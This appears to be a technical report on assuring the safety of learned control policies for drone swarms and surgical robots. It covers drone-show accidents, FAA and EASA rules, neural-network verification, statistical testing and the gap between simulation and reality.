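Drones that detect each other directly depend less on radio. In *Distributed Stochastic Optimal Control for Pattern-Oriented Swarms* (2026), two swarms flew through each other without collisions, although they had no communication link between them. Each swarm treated the other's drones as obstacles with uncertain movements. In an indoor test, a swarm restored its formation after losing a drone. These swarms used a conventional planner, so the results show that such maneuvers are possible but provide little evidence about how a learned policy would perform.

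### What experiments with learned policies have found

Gadipudi and colleagues trained policies for three drones with a central filter that corrected unsafe commands, then flew the drones without it. They wanted to remove the filter because it needs every drone's state and proposed command at each step, and its number of constraints grows with the number of pairs of drones. The filter's calculation took 16.9 milliseconds for twenty drones, a third of the time available in each control step, while the policy took 0.6 milliseconds per drone at any team size.

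A policy trained by a standard reinforcement learning algorithm with the filter on had collisions in 98% of test episodes when the filter was switched off. The filter had prevented the policy from learning the consequences of unsafe commands and had kept near-collisions out of the training data. Gadipudi and colleagues therefore trained their own policy only on the corrected commands. They also generated artificial near-collisions and trained the policy to copy the filter's response to each one.

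In the simulated tests, drones started on a circle and flew around obstacles to the opposite side. With realistic limits on acceleration, three drones that sensed only their surroundings had no collisions in 600 episodes. A comparison method, CBF-RL, had collisions in 23% of episodes with two obstacles and 44% with four, but it was originally designed for single robots, so it is a fairly weak baseline. A true collision rate of about one in 200 episodes could also produce no collisions in 600.

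The same policy then flew in larger teams without retraining and had no collisions in teams of up to eight drones. When the starting points and goals were random, collisions occurred in less than 1% of episodes with up to sixteen drones and in 3.3% with twenty. The artificial near-collisions in training contributed most to this result. In a comparison with sixteen drones, 7% of episodes had a collision when training included them, compared with every episode when training left them out.

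Gadipudi and colleagues also flew groups of three and five real Crazyflies, palm-sized quadcopters, with no filter. In 17 of 18 flights, every drone reached its goal without contact. With so few flights, the true failure rate could be from well under 1% to about 27%. All the drones flew at one fixed height, and cameras in the room supplied their positions. The drones didn't exchange messages, but they depended on a link to a ground computer that ran the policy.

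The researchers prove that if the policy copies the filter closely enough, its errors cannot add up to a collision. But for machines with limited acceleration, allowing for the time between control steps can use up most of the safety margin, so the researchers rely on tests instead. In example B, this kind of training would be a good way to make the policy less dependent on its filter, but it would not justify removing the filter.

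*LEARN* (2025) tested a learned navigation policy on teams of 8 to 24 quadcopters. As the team grew, the overall success rate fell from 88% to 16% and the rate of collisions between drones rose from 8.9% to 28.1%, so a test with eight drones was a poor guide to how 24 would perform. *LEARN* calls the increase in collisions "sublinear", but the rate slightly more than tripled while the team tripled, though it grew more slowly than the number of pairs of drones, which rose from 28 to 276. A conventional planner called HDSM deteriorated more, so the difficulty isn't limited to learned policies.

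### When one cause affects every drone

Suppose each of six drones has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing during a flight. If the failures are independent, the chance that all six fail together is one in a billion billion. But if one failure in ten has a cause that affects every drone, such as a software error or jammed satellite signals, all six fail together once in 10,000 flights. Engineers call this common-cause failure, and adding more identical drones does not protect against it.

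A drone show over Melbourne's harbour in July 2023 lost 427 of its 500 drones because of wind. DroneXL (2025) reports that the drones' wind limit was 8 m/s, the same as the illustrative limit for example B, and that errors appeared within 30 seconds. According to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report (ATSB, 2025), the ground computer displayed the wind speed, but the pilot did not know that it did, and the computer could not raise an alert. The swarm kept flying in wind more than twice the limit.

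Drones drifted out of position and collided. The pilot ordered the swarm to hold position and tried to bring back the drones with the worst errors one by one, according to ATSB's *Docklands drone swarm accident highlights importance of system knowledge, active alerting*. The computer then lost its connection to almost 400 drones, most of which descended into the water. Holding position is a reasonable response to many faults, but it could not work here because the emergency began when drones could not fly against the wind.

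A setup error was the shared cause of the drone show accident in Orlando in December 2024. The operator, Sky Elements, had 500 drones on the ground, each weighing about 1 kg. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) said in its *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* that the file with the final flight paths had not reached the drones. According to its later findings, summarised in WDBO's *NTSB* (2026), the show centre was about 5 m from the correct place, which made the software assign drones to the wrong paths. The heading was also wrong by 7 degrees, which moved the show about 18 m closer to the audience. Drones crossed paths during take-off and collided, and one seriously injured a seven-year-old boy.

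When the crew adjusted the show's centre, the change reached only 498 of the 500 drones. The company had no formal process for a second person to check the settings. The pilot let the remaining drones finish the show because pausing it and recovering them in mid-air seemed more dangerous. The FAA later suspended a pilot's licence over the show.

Light-show drones follow preprogrammed paths, so neither accident involved a learned policy. But example B has the same weaknesses, and its shared policy adds another. Training six different policies would reduce the added risk but give each drone unfamiliar partners. It is probably better to keep one policy and make the monitor and recovery autopilot as different from it as possible. The operator could also send one drone to test the conditions before launching the other five.

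### What authorities require

The FAA's recent light-show waivers contain some of the most detailed binding conditions for flying several drones at once. The FAA issued two of them to Sky Elements. The FAA *Certificate of Waiver and Authorization* (2026) from June allows up to 1,000 drones. The FAA *Certificate of Waiver and Authorization* (2026) from August allowed up to 18,825 at one site in Texas until the end of October.

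Both waivers require two boundaries around the flight area. A drone that crosses the inner one must return home or land, and a drone that crosses the outer one must switch off its motors. Spectators must stay outside a further restricted area. For the larger show, the operator had to calculate the width of this area from how far a drone could travel as it fell, allowing for height, speed and wind. The operator must also measure the wind on site and check it again within ten minutes of launch. Two certified pilots must sign the checklist. These checks address the kinds of mistake that caused the accidents in Melbourne and Orlando.

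Europe has no specific rules for drone swarms, according to Drones' *Regulatory-Compliant Integration of Drone Swarms*, so each operator has to justify its own method under SORA. JARUS, the group that developed SORA, has published an annex on managing several simultaneous flights. The annex covers drones that fly relative to one another and drones that fly independently, according to Unmanned Airspace's *New JARUS document CS-UAS Annex B supports multiple simultaneous unmanned operations*. JARUS documents are recommendations that operators have to follow only if an authority adopts them.

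| Subject | US light-show waivers | Europe, under SORA | Still case by case for example B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separation | Simulation before the show, but no minimum distance between drones | The operator's own method | Whether 37 m is enough, and how to prove that the drones keep to it |
| Lost links | An alert for each drone and automatic emergency actions | The operator's contingency procedures | How long a drone may continue without messages |
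| Common causes | No single failure may endanger another drone, and crews test new firmware away from the public | EASA recommends a search for them when drones fly relative to one another | Whether a shared policy needs a different kind of backup |
| Emergency landing | Hold and land the show if five drones behave abnormally. Land at once after a fire, three breaches of the outer boundary, or a collision without a normal failsafe response | A planned landing | Where six drones can land near a power line, and in what order |

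The operator of example B would have to adapt the American conditions. Five abnormal drones are a small part of a show with 1,000 but nearly the whole of a team of six, so the operator should probably stop the inspection after the first abnormal drone. The operator would also need different evidence on separation. A computer can check the planned paths in a show for conflicts before take-off, even when 18,825 drones form about 177 million pairs. This check is not possible for a learned policy, because it chooses its path during the flight.

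Both waivers apply only to the drone models and control software in the application, and the operator must report the number of collisions between drones every quarter. Neither may be combined with another waiver unless the FAA specifically authorises it. Example B needs two waivers, so its operator should request them together and present one safety argument for the combination.

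## Verifying the policy and deciding how much testing is enough

Since nobody can check a learned policy's path before take-off, the developer can instead try to prove that the policy never does certain things, search a simulator for failures, or run enough trials to estimate an upper limit on its failure rate. Official numbers exist only for drone trials.

### Proving a property of a network

Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a network's outputs have a stated property for every input in a chosen region, including inputs that nobody tested. A program calculates limits on each output over the whole region and proves the property if those limits satisfy it. The program disproves the property if it finds a counterexample, which is an input that breaks the property.

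Suppose a tiny network for example A receives the distance to the vessel, *d*, in millimetres and returns the speed at which the tip approaches it, *y*, in mm/s. It has two neurons, each of which outputs zero when its sum is negative:

*h*₁ = max(0, *d* − 2), *h*₂ = max(0, *d* − 1), *y* = *h*₁ − *h*₂.

The property is that the tip never approaches the vessel when they are 6 mm apart or less, so *y* must not exceed zero for any *d* from 0 to 6.

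The simplest method works through the network layer by layer, as *Automated Repair of Neural Networks* (2022) describes. Here *h*₁ is between 0 and 4 and *h*₂ is between 0 and 5, so *y* is between −5 and 4. This range is correct but too wide, because it combines the largest *h*₁ with the smallest *h*₂, and no single distance produces both.

The program can then split the region at 2 mm. Below 2 mm, *h*₁ is zero and *h*₂ is at most 1, so *y* is between −1 and 0. Above 2 mm, both neurons are active, and *y* = (*d* − 2) − (*d* − 1) = −1. The property holds in both parts, which completes the proof. In a larger network, every neuron that could be either active or inactive can double the number of cases, and most of the computation in good tools goes toward avoiding splits.

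### From ACAS Xu to current tools

The classic test case is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. Its developers stored its decisions in a lookup table of more than 2 GB, which researchers compressed into 45 small neural networks. Each network has 300 neurons and about 13,000 parameters, takes in five numbers describing the two aircraft, and scores five possible turn advisories. *Reluplex* (2017) introduced a program that could prove or refute properties of these networks, such as whether they give the right advisory when an intruder is close. Some of the original queries took days, and others never finished.

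The same queries now take minutes at most. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu queries within 116 seconds each, proving 139 and refuting 47. EASA chose ACAS Xu as one of three test cases for its MLEAP project.

The competition is growing quickly. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports 8 teams and 25 sets of problems. The 2026 edition had 13 tools and 30 sets. The table shows some results for the 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, which settled 94% of queries in the main track.

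| Problem | Parameters in the network | Queries | Settled in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu advisories | 13,000 | 186 | 186 |
| Image classifier, with changes to some or all pixels | 138 million | 18 | 18 |
| Image classifiers, with queries chosen partly for difficulty | Not stated | 60 | 38 |
| Small vision transformers, a newer type of image network | About 70,000 | 200 | 123 |
| Steering an aircraft along a taxiway by camera | 203,000 | 60 | 60 |
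| Stability of a simulated quadcopter | 275 | 80 | 80 |
| Safety certificates for simulated control tasks | 1,000 to 4,000 | 12 | 12 |

A network's size alone is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The tool settled every query on a network with 138 million parameters but left more than a third unsettled on networks about two thousand times smaller. Difficulty also depends on the type of network and the width of the input region. A proof about small changes to one photograph covers very few of the images a camera will capture.

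Verification tools also make mistakes. NeuralSAT, which came fourth in the competition, gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The winner gave one such answer, on a set of problems with deliberately hidden counterexamples. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer queries, but the people who set those queries had removed most cases with known counterexamples, so the competition had little chance of exposing a false proof. A developer should run at least two independent tools. Ladner and colleagues would eventually like to require tools to produce proofs that other software can check.

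Rounding can also change a verifier's result. On 50 queries about a car's cruise control, α,β-CROWN proved 34 and refuted 16, while two other tools refuted 17, so at least one query got conflicting results. The competition penalised none of the tools, presumably because the disputed counterexample violated the property by less than the 0.0001 that the rules allow for rounding. A developer should therefore prove each property with some margin, using the version of the network that will run on the robot.

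### From one decision to the whole flight

Each ACAS Xu query concerns a single decision, but a series of reasonable decisions can still end in a collision, so a closed-loop proof has to include how the aircraft moves after each one. One method divides the possible states into small cells, uses a verifier to find which advisories the network can give in each cell, and calculates which cells the aircraft could reach next. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) used this kind of reachability analysis to verify two simplified systems modelled on the ACAS X family. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) worked backwards from collisions and found that the early ACAS Xu networks themselves were unsafe.

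The last two rows of the table show a newer approach, in which researchers join the controller, a model of the machine and a safety function into one network, then check a single step. If every state that the function rates as safe leads to another such state, the machine can never leave the safe set. A control barrier function works on the same principle. The winner proved 68 of the quadcopter queries and refuted 12. It also proved six certificates and refuted six others.

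These closed-loop problems are small, with two to six numbers in the state. The surgical policy of Hu and colleagues also has six numbers in its state, so a proof for something like it may be feasible. In example B, each of the six drones has three position and three speed values, which makes 36 in total, so verifying properties of one drone or one pair is more realistic.

A camera makes the proof harder because an image contains thousands of numbers. In the taxiway problem, researchers replaced the camera with a second network that generates an image from the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers for variations in the surroundings. That reduces the input to four numbers, but a proof covers only images that the second network can generate. A similar proof for example A would not cover smoke if its image-generating network never produced smoke. Any closed-loop proof also depends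 on the model of how the machine or tissue moves.

### Searching for failures

When a proof is out of reach, the developer can look for failures in a simulator. Random trials are inefficient because most of them are uneventful. Adaptive stress testing, which Ritchie Lee and colleagues introduced in 2015 for an aircraft collision-avoidance system, trains a second program to make the first one fail. The second program controls disturbances such as gusts, sensor errors and late messages. It earns a reward for causing a failure and loses points for using unlikely disturbances. In effect, it looks for the sequence of disturbances *x*₁, *x*₂, …, *x*ₜ that ends in a failure and has the largest total

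log *p*(*x*₁) + log *p*(*x*₂) + … + log *p*(*x*ₜ),

where *p* is the probability of each disturbance. Until it finds a failure, a penalty based on how narrowly the policy escaped guides the search.

Suppose a drone in example B hits the wires after an extreme gust that occurs once in a million flights, or after three moderate gusts in a row, each with a probability of 1 in 20. If the moderate gusts are independent, all three occur in one flight in 8,000, so the search favours that sequence. A thousand random flights would probably miss both failures.

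The search produces a failure scenario that engineers can study and add to the training, but it doesn't measure how often the policy would fail in normal use. If the search causes 40 crashes in 1,000 simulated flights, the 4% reflects how strongly the program pushed the simulations toward failure. A search that finds no failures is also weak evidence of safety, because it may not have covered the conditions that cause them.

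### Estimating the rate of a rare failure

Importance sampling also makes failures more common in the simulator, but it then corrects for having done so. The developer draws disturbances from an artificial distribution *q* instead of the real one, *p*, and estimates the failure rate as

(1/*n*) Σ *F*ᵢ *p*(*x*ᵢ)/*q*(*x*ᵢ),

where *F*ᵢ is 1 if trial *i* failed and 0 if it did not.

Suppose strong gusts occur in one real flight in 1,000, but the developer puts them in half of 10,000 simulated flights. Each flight with a gust then has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. If 100 of the flights with gusts crash and no others do, the estimated rate is 100 × 0.002/10,000, or one crash in 50,000 flights. With ordinary random trials, the developer would need about five million flights to see 100 crashes.

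The estimate is only as accurate as the assumed frequency of gusts. If gusts are five times as common at the real site, crashes are too. The estimate also gives little information about flights without gusts, because a single crash among those 5,000 would have a weight of almost 2 and make the estimate about eleven times as high. The developer needs the rule of three to judge how much reassurance 5,000 flights without a crash provide.

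### The rule of three

If a policy fails with probability *p* in each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The largest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, which gives

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

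This is the upper limit at 95% confidence. If the true rate were any higher, fewer than 5% of such test campaigns would finish without a failure. After the 5,000 crash-free flights in the last example, the crash rate in flights without strong gusts could therefore still be as high as 3 in 5,000, which is 30 times the overall estimate.

The rule also explains the size of the tests in the training record for example A. The requirement was that fewer than one operation in 1,000 contain a forbidden command, and 3,000 operations without one are just enough to show this. If one failure occurs, the limit rises to about 4.7/*n*, so the developer would need about 4,700 operations.

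A policy that only just meets its target will nearly always fail such a test. Even one ten times better than the target has a 74% chance of completing it without a failure.

### Flight hours for example B

For drones, each flight hour counts as a trial and each loss of control as a failure. The loss-of-control rate that SORA assigns to each SAIL directly determines the number of flight hours to test.

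| SAIL | Highest acceptable rate | Failure-free hours needed | Days for six drones flying 8 hours a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| II | 1 per 100 hours | 300 | 6 |
| III | 1 per 1,000 hours | 3,000 | 63 |
| IV | 1 per 10,000 hours | 30,000 | 625 |
| V | 1 per 100,000 hours | 300,000 | 6,250, or about 17 years |

Regulators use the same arithmetic. EASA's *Functional Test Based Means of Compliance with SC Light-UAS* (2022) cites the rule of three and sets a nominal 3,000 test hours for SAIL III. Following this document is one accepted way to meet many of EASA's design requirements for medium-risk drones. Guidance from the UK's Civil Aviation Authority, *GM1 Article 11 Annex E*, lists 30, 300, 3,000 and 30,000 hours without a failure for SAIL I to IV. EASA accepts such tests as evidence for some operational safety objectives up to SAIL IV but considers them infeasible at SAIL V and VI.

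EASA kept its nominal figure of 3,000 hours, although several commenters thought it was too many. In the published responses to comments on EASA's *Functional Test Based Means of Compliance with SC Light-UAS*, the Spanish authority asked for 300 hours, a Finnish company proposed about 700, and the drone maker XSUN asked why a target of one loss of control per 1,000 hours did not require just 1,000 hours of testing. A drone that loses control once per 1,000 hours on average still has a 37% chance of flying 1,000 hours without doing so, and 300 hours without a loss of control shows only the SAIL II rate. EASA may, however, accept some ground or laboratory tests instead of flights, as well as hours from earlier operations at a lower SAIL.

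The FAA raised a different objection, that some risks depend on the number of events, such as take-offs and landings, rather than the number of hours flown. This matters in example B because an hour of hovering beside one pylon tests much less than an hour with twenty approaches to the wires.

The test flights have to cover the whole range of intended operations, including its limits, and use at least three aircraft. They should also allow for pilots with limited experience. EASA says that the ASTM standard the method relies on already covers the number of aircraft per pilot, so the developer of example B should test with one pilot supervising all six drones.

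At SAIL II, example B doesn't have to fly any set number of test hours. EASA suggests no more than 300 for a designer who volunteers for design verification at that level, which takes little effort for evidence about a policy with no record. At SAIL III, EASA's *Means of compliance for the design of UAS operated in SAIL III* now lets designers declare compliance with a separate set of design requirements, and advises those who prefer functional tests to ask their national authority for guidance. At SAIL IV, the UK CAA's *OSO 4* allows functional testing as an alternative to building essential components to an airworthiness design standard.

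Flight hours may still not be enough to verify the policy itself. The UK CAA warns that time-based tests can't accurately assess some systems, such as software, and recommends analyses such as code coverage and model checking. Code coverage works badly for neural networks, so the developer would need to offer formal verification or a run-time monitor instead.

### When an hour is not a full trial

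The rule of three assumes independent trials. Six drones flying for an hour share the same wind, ground station and policy, so they provide less information than one drone flying on six different days. A standard statistical correction reduces six drone hours to

6/(1 + 5ρ),

where ρ is the correlation between the drones' failures. If ρ is 0.2, the six hours count as three. If every failure affects the whole team, they count as one. The developer can't estimate ρ from a test without failures. It would be cautious to count drone hours for faults such as worn motors and team hours for anything the drones share. For shared faults, SAIL III would then require 3,000 hours of the team flying together, or 18,000 drone hours.

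Changing the design can also add test hours. EASA requires the developer to freeze the configuration before testing, and the FAA asked whether each fix would restart the hour count. EASA replied that a change generally needs dedicated tests, not another 3,000 hours, although in extreme cases the developer may have to restart the whole campaign.

That flexibility makes sense for a new propeller because engineers can work out which earlier results it affects. But retraining can change every weight in the network, and nobody can tell from the weights which behaviour has stayed the same. The developer should assume that retraining resets the count unless the authority agrees otherwise.

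Retraining until a version passes also makes the result look too good, just as choosing the best of several training runs does. If every version loses control on average once per 1,000 hours, the chance that at least one of 14 versions flies 3,000 hours without a failure is about 51%. Few developers could make that many attempts in real flight, but it is easy to do in a simulator.

A measured failure rate also applies only to the conditions of the test. Suppose a drone loses control once per 10,000 hours in light wind and once per 100 hours in strong wind. If the wind is strong for 1% of the test, the drone loses control about once per 5,000 hours on average, well within the SAIL III rate. On a ridge where the wind is strong 20% of the time, the same drone loses control about once per 480 hours.

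For this reason, the UK CAA lets operators use their flight record to move to a higher SAIL only under the same operating conditions. In its example, an operator flies at SAIL II over areas with up to 500 people per square kilometre. After 3,000 hours with no loss of control, the CAA may let the operator fly over areas with up to 5,000 people per square kilometre, as long as it deals with any new hazards. The operator of example B could gather evidence for flying over busier areas during paid work, provided that it doesn't keep retraining the policy.

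### Why a trial cannot settle example A

Suppose the target for example A is at most one serious injury caused by the policy per 10,000 procedures. By the rule of three, showing that the policy meets this target requires 30,000 procedures without such an injury. If ten hospitals each performed five procedures a week for 50 weeks a year, the trial would take 12 years, and the developer would probably want to replace the policy long before then.

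Even that calculation is optimistic, because surgeons also injure vessels and investigators can't always tell whether the policy contributed. A trial comparing the policy with ordinary surgery wouldn't have to determine what caused each injury, but it would need far more patients. To have an 80% chance of detecting an increase from one injury per 10,000 patients to two, it would need about 235,000 patients in each group.

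A trial of 300 patients can still rule out a very dangerous policy, since zero injuries would put the upper limit on the injury rate at 1 in 100. It can also measure more frequent events, such as how often the limiter blocks a command or the surgeon takes over. But evidence for the 1 in 10,000 target has to come from testing each step that leads to an injury. The test results below are invented.

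| Step | Test | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| The policy commands the tip towards the vessel when it is too close | None in 3,000 simulated operations | 1 in 1,000 operations |
| The limiter fails to stop the tip | No failures in 30,000 dangerous commands on the bench | 1 in 10,000 commands |
| The contact tears the vessel | 4 tears in 100 contacts with animal vessels | 1 in 10 contacts |

The bench test would take less than four days at one command every ten seconds, though the developer would have to vary the conditions to make the trials independent. The first limit holds only in the simulator, so the figure from multiplying all three limits, one torn vessel in 100 million operations, is not credible. The next section considers how much simulated results should count. The other two limits alone give one torn vessel in 100,000 operations, the figure from the hazard analysis, so the claim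 depends mainly on the limiter.

Smoke could still cause the limiter and the policy to fail together. If this led to contact with the vessel in one operation in 1,000, and one contact in ten tore the vessel, smoke alone would cause one injury in 10,000 operations, the most the target allows. The developer should test for such shared causes directly, and apply the same analysis to other injuries, such as those from pulling too hard.

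The first direct test of the target would come after approval. If 100 hospitals each used the robot for 300 procedures a year, they would reach 30,000 in the first year.

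## Moving from simulation to tissue, patients and flight

Version 1.1 of the policy in example A passed its tests in 6,000 simulated operations. Those results apply to a patient only if the simulated tissue, camera and arm resemble living tissue and real hardware. The simulation-to-reality gap is the difference between how a policy performs in a simulator and on the physical system. Developers can narrow this gap during training, but they also have to measure what remains and then test the policy in stages, starting where a failure would do the least harm.

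### Where simulators go wrong

| Cause | What the simulator may get wrong | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|
| Soft tissue | Stiffness, tearing, and how organs attach to each other | The instrument in example A pulls too hard or drags the vessel along |
| Bleeding and smoke | Many simulators leave them out | The policy loses sight of the vessel |
| Camera images | Reflections from wet tissue, glare and blur | The policy misjudges a distance |
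| Cable-driven arms | Stretch and friction in the cables between motor and tip | The tip is not where the motor sensors indicate |
| Aerodynamics | Airflow close to a pylon, or weaker thrust from a low battery | A drone in example B brakes more slowly than expected |
| Wind | Gusts and turbulence around structures | A drone drifts towards the wires |
| Delay | Time for image processing, messages and motors | The policy acts on old information |
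| Sensor noise | Real errors can drift or persist for seconds | A drone stays in the wrong place |

Modest errors can break a requirement. In the hazard analysis for example A, the arm gets the command to stop pulling at 2.4 N because the force rises another 0.6 N before the arm stops moving. If a patient's tissue is twice as stiff, the rise is 1.2 N and the pull peaks at 3.6 N, above the 3 N limit.

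Delay can matter just as much. In *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*, Yee, Oh and colleagues (2026) measured it on the type of robot arm they later used to remove the appendix from live rabbits. The arm did not move for 85 milliseconds after a command, then caught up gradually with a time constant of 205 milliseconds. At 20 mm/s, the tip of such an arm would trail its commands by about 5.8 mm (20 mm/s × 0.29 s). It would also travel that far after the commands stopped, but Example A's 6 mm margin allows only 3 mm for stopping.

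Training data can contain delays too. In one set of recordings by Yee and colleagues, the instrument's depth readings lagged about a third of a second behind its angle readings. A policy trained without correcting this lifted the appendix in 19% of simulated attempts, compared with 81% after the correction. The uncorrected policy had a smaller average error on recorded demonstrations, so a test on recordings alone would have favoured the worse policy.

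Blood and smoke are hard to simulate, and they cause errors even in vision systems trained on real operations. Gao, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *An Expertise Transfer Framework For Autonomous Surgical Assistance*, built a system that moves the camera during kidney removal and tested it in live pigs. When blood or smoke covered the view, its network could misclassify a pause as active surgery. It recognised pauses correctly 74% of the time, compared with 87% to 97% for the three working phases. Misclassifying a pause does little harm when the robot only holds a camera, but could do more when it holds a retractor, which has to keep holding tissue when the view disappears.

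The gap between simulation and reality varies widely. *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics* (Shahid, Fatima and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 220 studies and found only seven that tested the same surgical policy in simulation and on a physical system. Success rates on the physical system ranged from 50 percentage points lower than in simulation to 10 points higher. Average position errors differed by no more than 0.61 mm, but an average can hide the occasional large error that reaches a vessel.

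### Narrowing the gap

System identification means measuring the real machine and adjusting the simulator to match. An engineer can move an arm back and forth at different speeds, record its response and fit the delay. This works well for properties that stay constant, but an arm's cables wear after the measurement. It also can't capture an effect that the simulator has no equation for. Tissue is even harder to match because it may differ in the next patient. Yee and colleagues built their simulated organs from depth images of a real rabbit, but used typical stiffness values instead of fitting them to the animal.

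Domain randomisation trains the policy on many versions of the simulator instead of one. Before each episode, the program draws a set of properties ξ, such as stiffness, delay and lighting, from chosen ranges. Training then looks for the policy π with the highest average reward over all of them:

maximise over π: E_ξ[ E[*r*₁ + *r*₂ + … + *r*ₜ | π, ξ] ].

A policy that works across a wide range of simulated properties is more likely to work on the real system, whose exact properties are unknown. However, the real values still have to fall within the simulated ranges. If each of five independent properties has a 90% chance of doing so, the chance that all five do is only 59%. Randomisation also does not teach a policy to handle conditions that were not varied, such as smoke when only the lighting changes. As with constrained training, a good average can hide failures in unusual patients.

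Wide ranges can also make a policy without memory overly cautious, because it needs one response that suits every version of the aircraft, as Raguse, Kracke and colleagues (2026) explain in *Safe Learning-Based Adaptive Augmentation Control for Fixed-Wing UAV under Uncertainty*. They give the policy its recent observations so that it can infer which version it is flying. They tested this only on a simulated aircraft.

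Another option is to search for the worst case. *Verification & Validation (V&V) of Reinforcement Learning based Online Adaptive Flight Control* (Konatala, Müller and colleagues, 2024) does this for a self-learning controller intended for a Cessna Citation II business jet. A search program shifted the simulated aircraft's centre of gravity by a few centimetres and varied its aerodynamic properties by up to 10% to find the combination that the controller handled worst. The team then retuned the controller for that combination. The result again depends on the ranges chosen, but the search can find rare bad combinations that an average would hide.

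Developers can also fine-tune the policy, which means continuing its training on real data. This exposes it to effects that nobody thought to simulate. But the data are scarce and come mostly from safe situations, since no surgeon will touch a vessel on purpose to provide an example. Fine-tuning also changes the weights, so the developer has a new policy to test.

Yee and colleagues found that the kind of real data matters. They trained one version of their policy only on demonstrations from live rabbits, and another on data from dead rabbits first and then on the live demonstrations. The earlier training clearly reduced the error when only a quarter of the 849 live demonstrations were available, but the two versions were almost equal when all of them were used.

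### When a simulation counts as evidence

The main standard for the credibility of computational models of medical devices is V&V 40, which the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) published in 2018. The FDA's 2023 guidance on the subject, which is final but not binding, uses the same ideas.

Both start with the question of interest, which is the decision the simulation will help to make. The context of use then defines the simulation's role and the other evidence available. Yee and colleagues used their simulator only to rank 31 designs. They did not treat its results as an estimate of how often the top-ranked design would fail, because they consider transfer from simulated to real soft tissue unreliable.

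The developer then assesses model risk, which combines the simulation's influence on the decision with the harm a wrong decision could cause. A higher risk calls for stronger evidence from both verification, which shows that the software solves its equations correctly, and validation, which compares its predictions with physical measurements. The developer must also explain why those measurements are relevant to the intended use. For example, a good match with healthy pig tissue at room temperature is weak support for predictions about inflamed human tissue.

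The FDA guidance covers physics-based models, not machine learning models. It therefore applies to the tissue and arm models in example A's simulator, but not to the policy or a neural network that generates the simulated camera images.

### A credibility plan for example A

The developer of example A could use the simulator to estimate how often the policy gives a forbidden command and how often the robot tears a vessel. The first rate determines how often the limiter interrupts the surgery. Almost all the evidence for it comes from the simulator, but a wrong estimate would mostly cause inconvenience as long as the limiter works. The estimate of vessel tears depends mainly on bench tests of the limiter, as the previous section explained, so the simulator should influence it as little as possible.

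The plan below is for the first question, with illustrative figures.

| Step | Entry for example A |
|---|---|
| Question of interest | Does the policy command the tip towards a vessel 6 mm away or less in fewer than 1 in 1,000 operations? |
| Context of use | The simulator estimates this rate for patients within the operating limits. It provides no evidence about bleeding or smoke |
| Model risk | Medium, because the simulator has a strong influence but an independent limiter protects the patient |
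| Verification | Halving the time step and the size of the tissue elements changes the peak force by less than 5% |
| Validation of the tissue | In pulls on 30 new tissue samples, the predicted force is within 0.3 N and the predicted vessel movement within 1 mm |
| Validation of the arm | In 1,000 stops at different speeds and loads, the predicted stopping distance is within 0.5 mm |
| Validation of the whole system | In 100 scenes run both in the simulator and on the bench, the closest distance to the vessel differs by no more than 1 mm |
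| Relevance | The team repeats the force and movement measurements in live animals and compares them with human data |
| If a check fails | The team corrects the simulator, repeats the check on new samples and tests the policy again |

The plan compares forces and distances because physical tests cannot confirm such a low failure rate. A hundred bench operations without a forbidden command would still be consistent with a failure rate of about 3%, which is 30 times the requirement. But every operation produces a force and a distance, so 100 operations are enough to reveal a serious mismatch.

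The permitted errors then reduce the safety margins. If the simulator may underestimate force by 0.3 N, simulated pulls must stay below 2.7 N to support a 3 N limit. If it may overestimate the distance to the vessel by 1 mm, the test should count commands given at 7 mm as forbidden.

### The aviation counterpart

Aviation has no single equivalent of V&V 40 for learned policies. Its most established practice is for flight simulators used to train pilots. Regulators compare the simulator with recordings from the real aircraft and set a tolerance for each manoeuvre. For a take-off, typical tolerances are 3 knots of airspeed and 1.5 degrees of pitch.

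Example B needs medium robustness for its procedures. At that level, SORA lets the operator use simulation instead of dedicated flight tests to show that emergency procedures work, but the operator must prove that the simulation is valid for that purpose. SORA does not specify how to prove this. The operator could use the pilot-training method by flying, say, 50 emergency stops towards a dummy power line in different winds and comparing each with the simulator's prediction.

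### From phantoms to live animals

Surgical researchers usually test first on artificial models, called phantoms, then on animal tissue outside the body (ex vivo), and then on live animals (in vivo) and patients.

The best-known early success, the Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot (STAR), relied on engineered planning software and markers on the tissue rather than a learned control policy, and a surgeon supervised it. It joined the cut ends of bowel in live pigs, first in open surgery in 2016 and then through keyhole incisions in four pigs in 2022. *ArthroCut* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that STAR's stitches in the open operations were more consistent than those of human surgeons.

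Most recent systems use imitation learning. Lu and colleagues trained a bone-cutting policy on recordings of 21 human knee replacements. *Trajectory Divergence Horizon Decision for Reliable Dual-Arm Surgical Subtask Manipulation* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used 600 demonstrations of needle and tissue handling. *SRT-H* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trained a policy for part of a gallbladder removal, and Yee and colleagues trained one for appendix surgery.

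| Study | Tested on | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Su and colleagues | Soft phantom, 20 trials per task | 60% success with a needle, 80% with tissue |
| Lu and colleagues | Artificial knee on a bench, seven trials | 86% average success over six cuts |
| Kim and colleagues | Eight pig gallbladders outside the body | 8 of 8 completed |
| Yee and colleagues | Four live rabbits | 3 of 4 completed |

The reinforcement learning result closest to example A is from 2025. Yonghao Long and colleagues trained policies in a simulator, then used them in a live animal to retract tissue, pick up gauze and place clips. Yee and colleagues note that those tasks did not involve electrosurgery, which cuts or seals tissue with an electric current.

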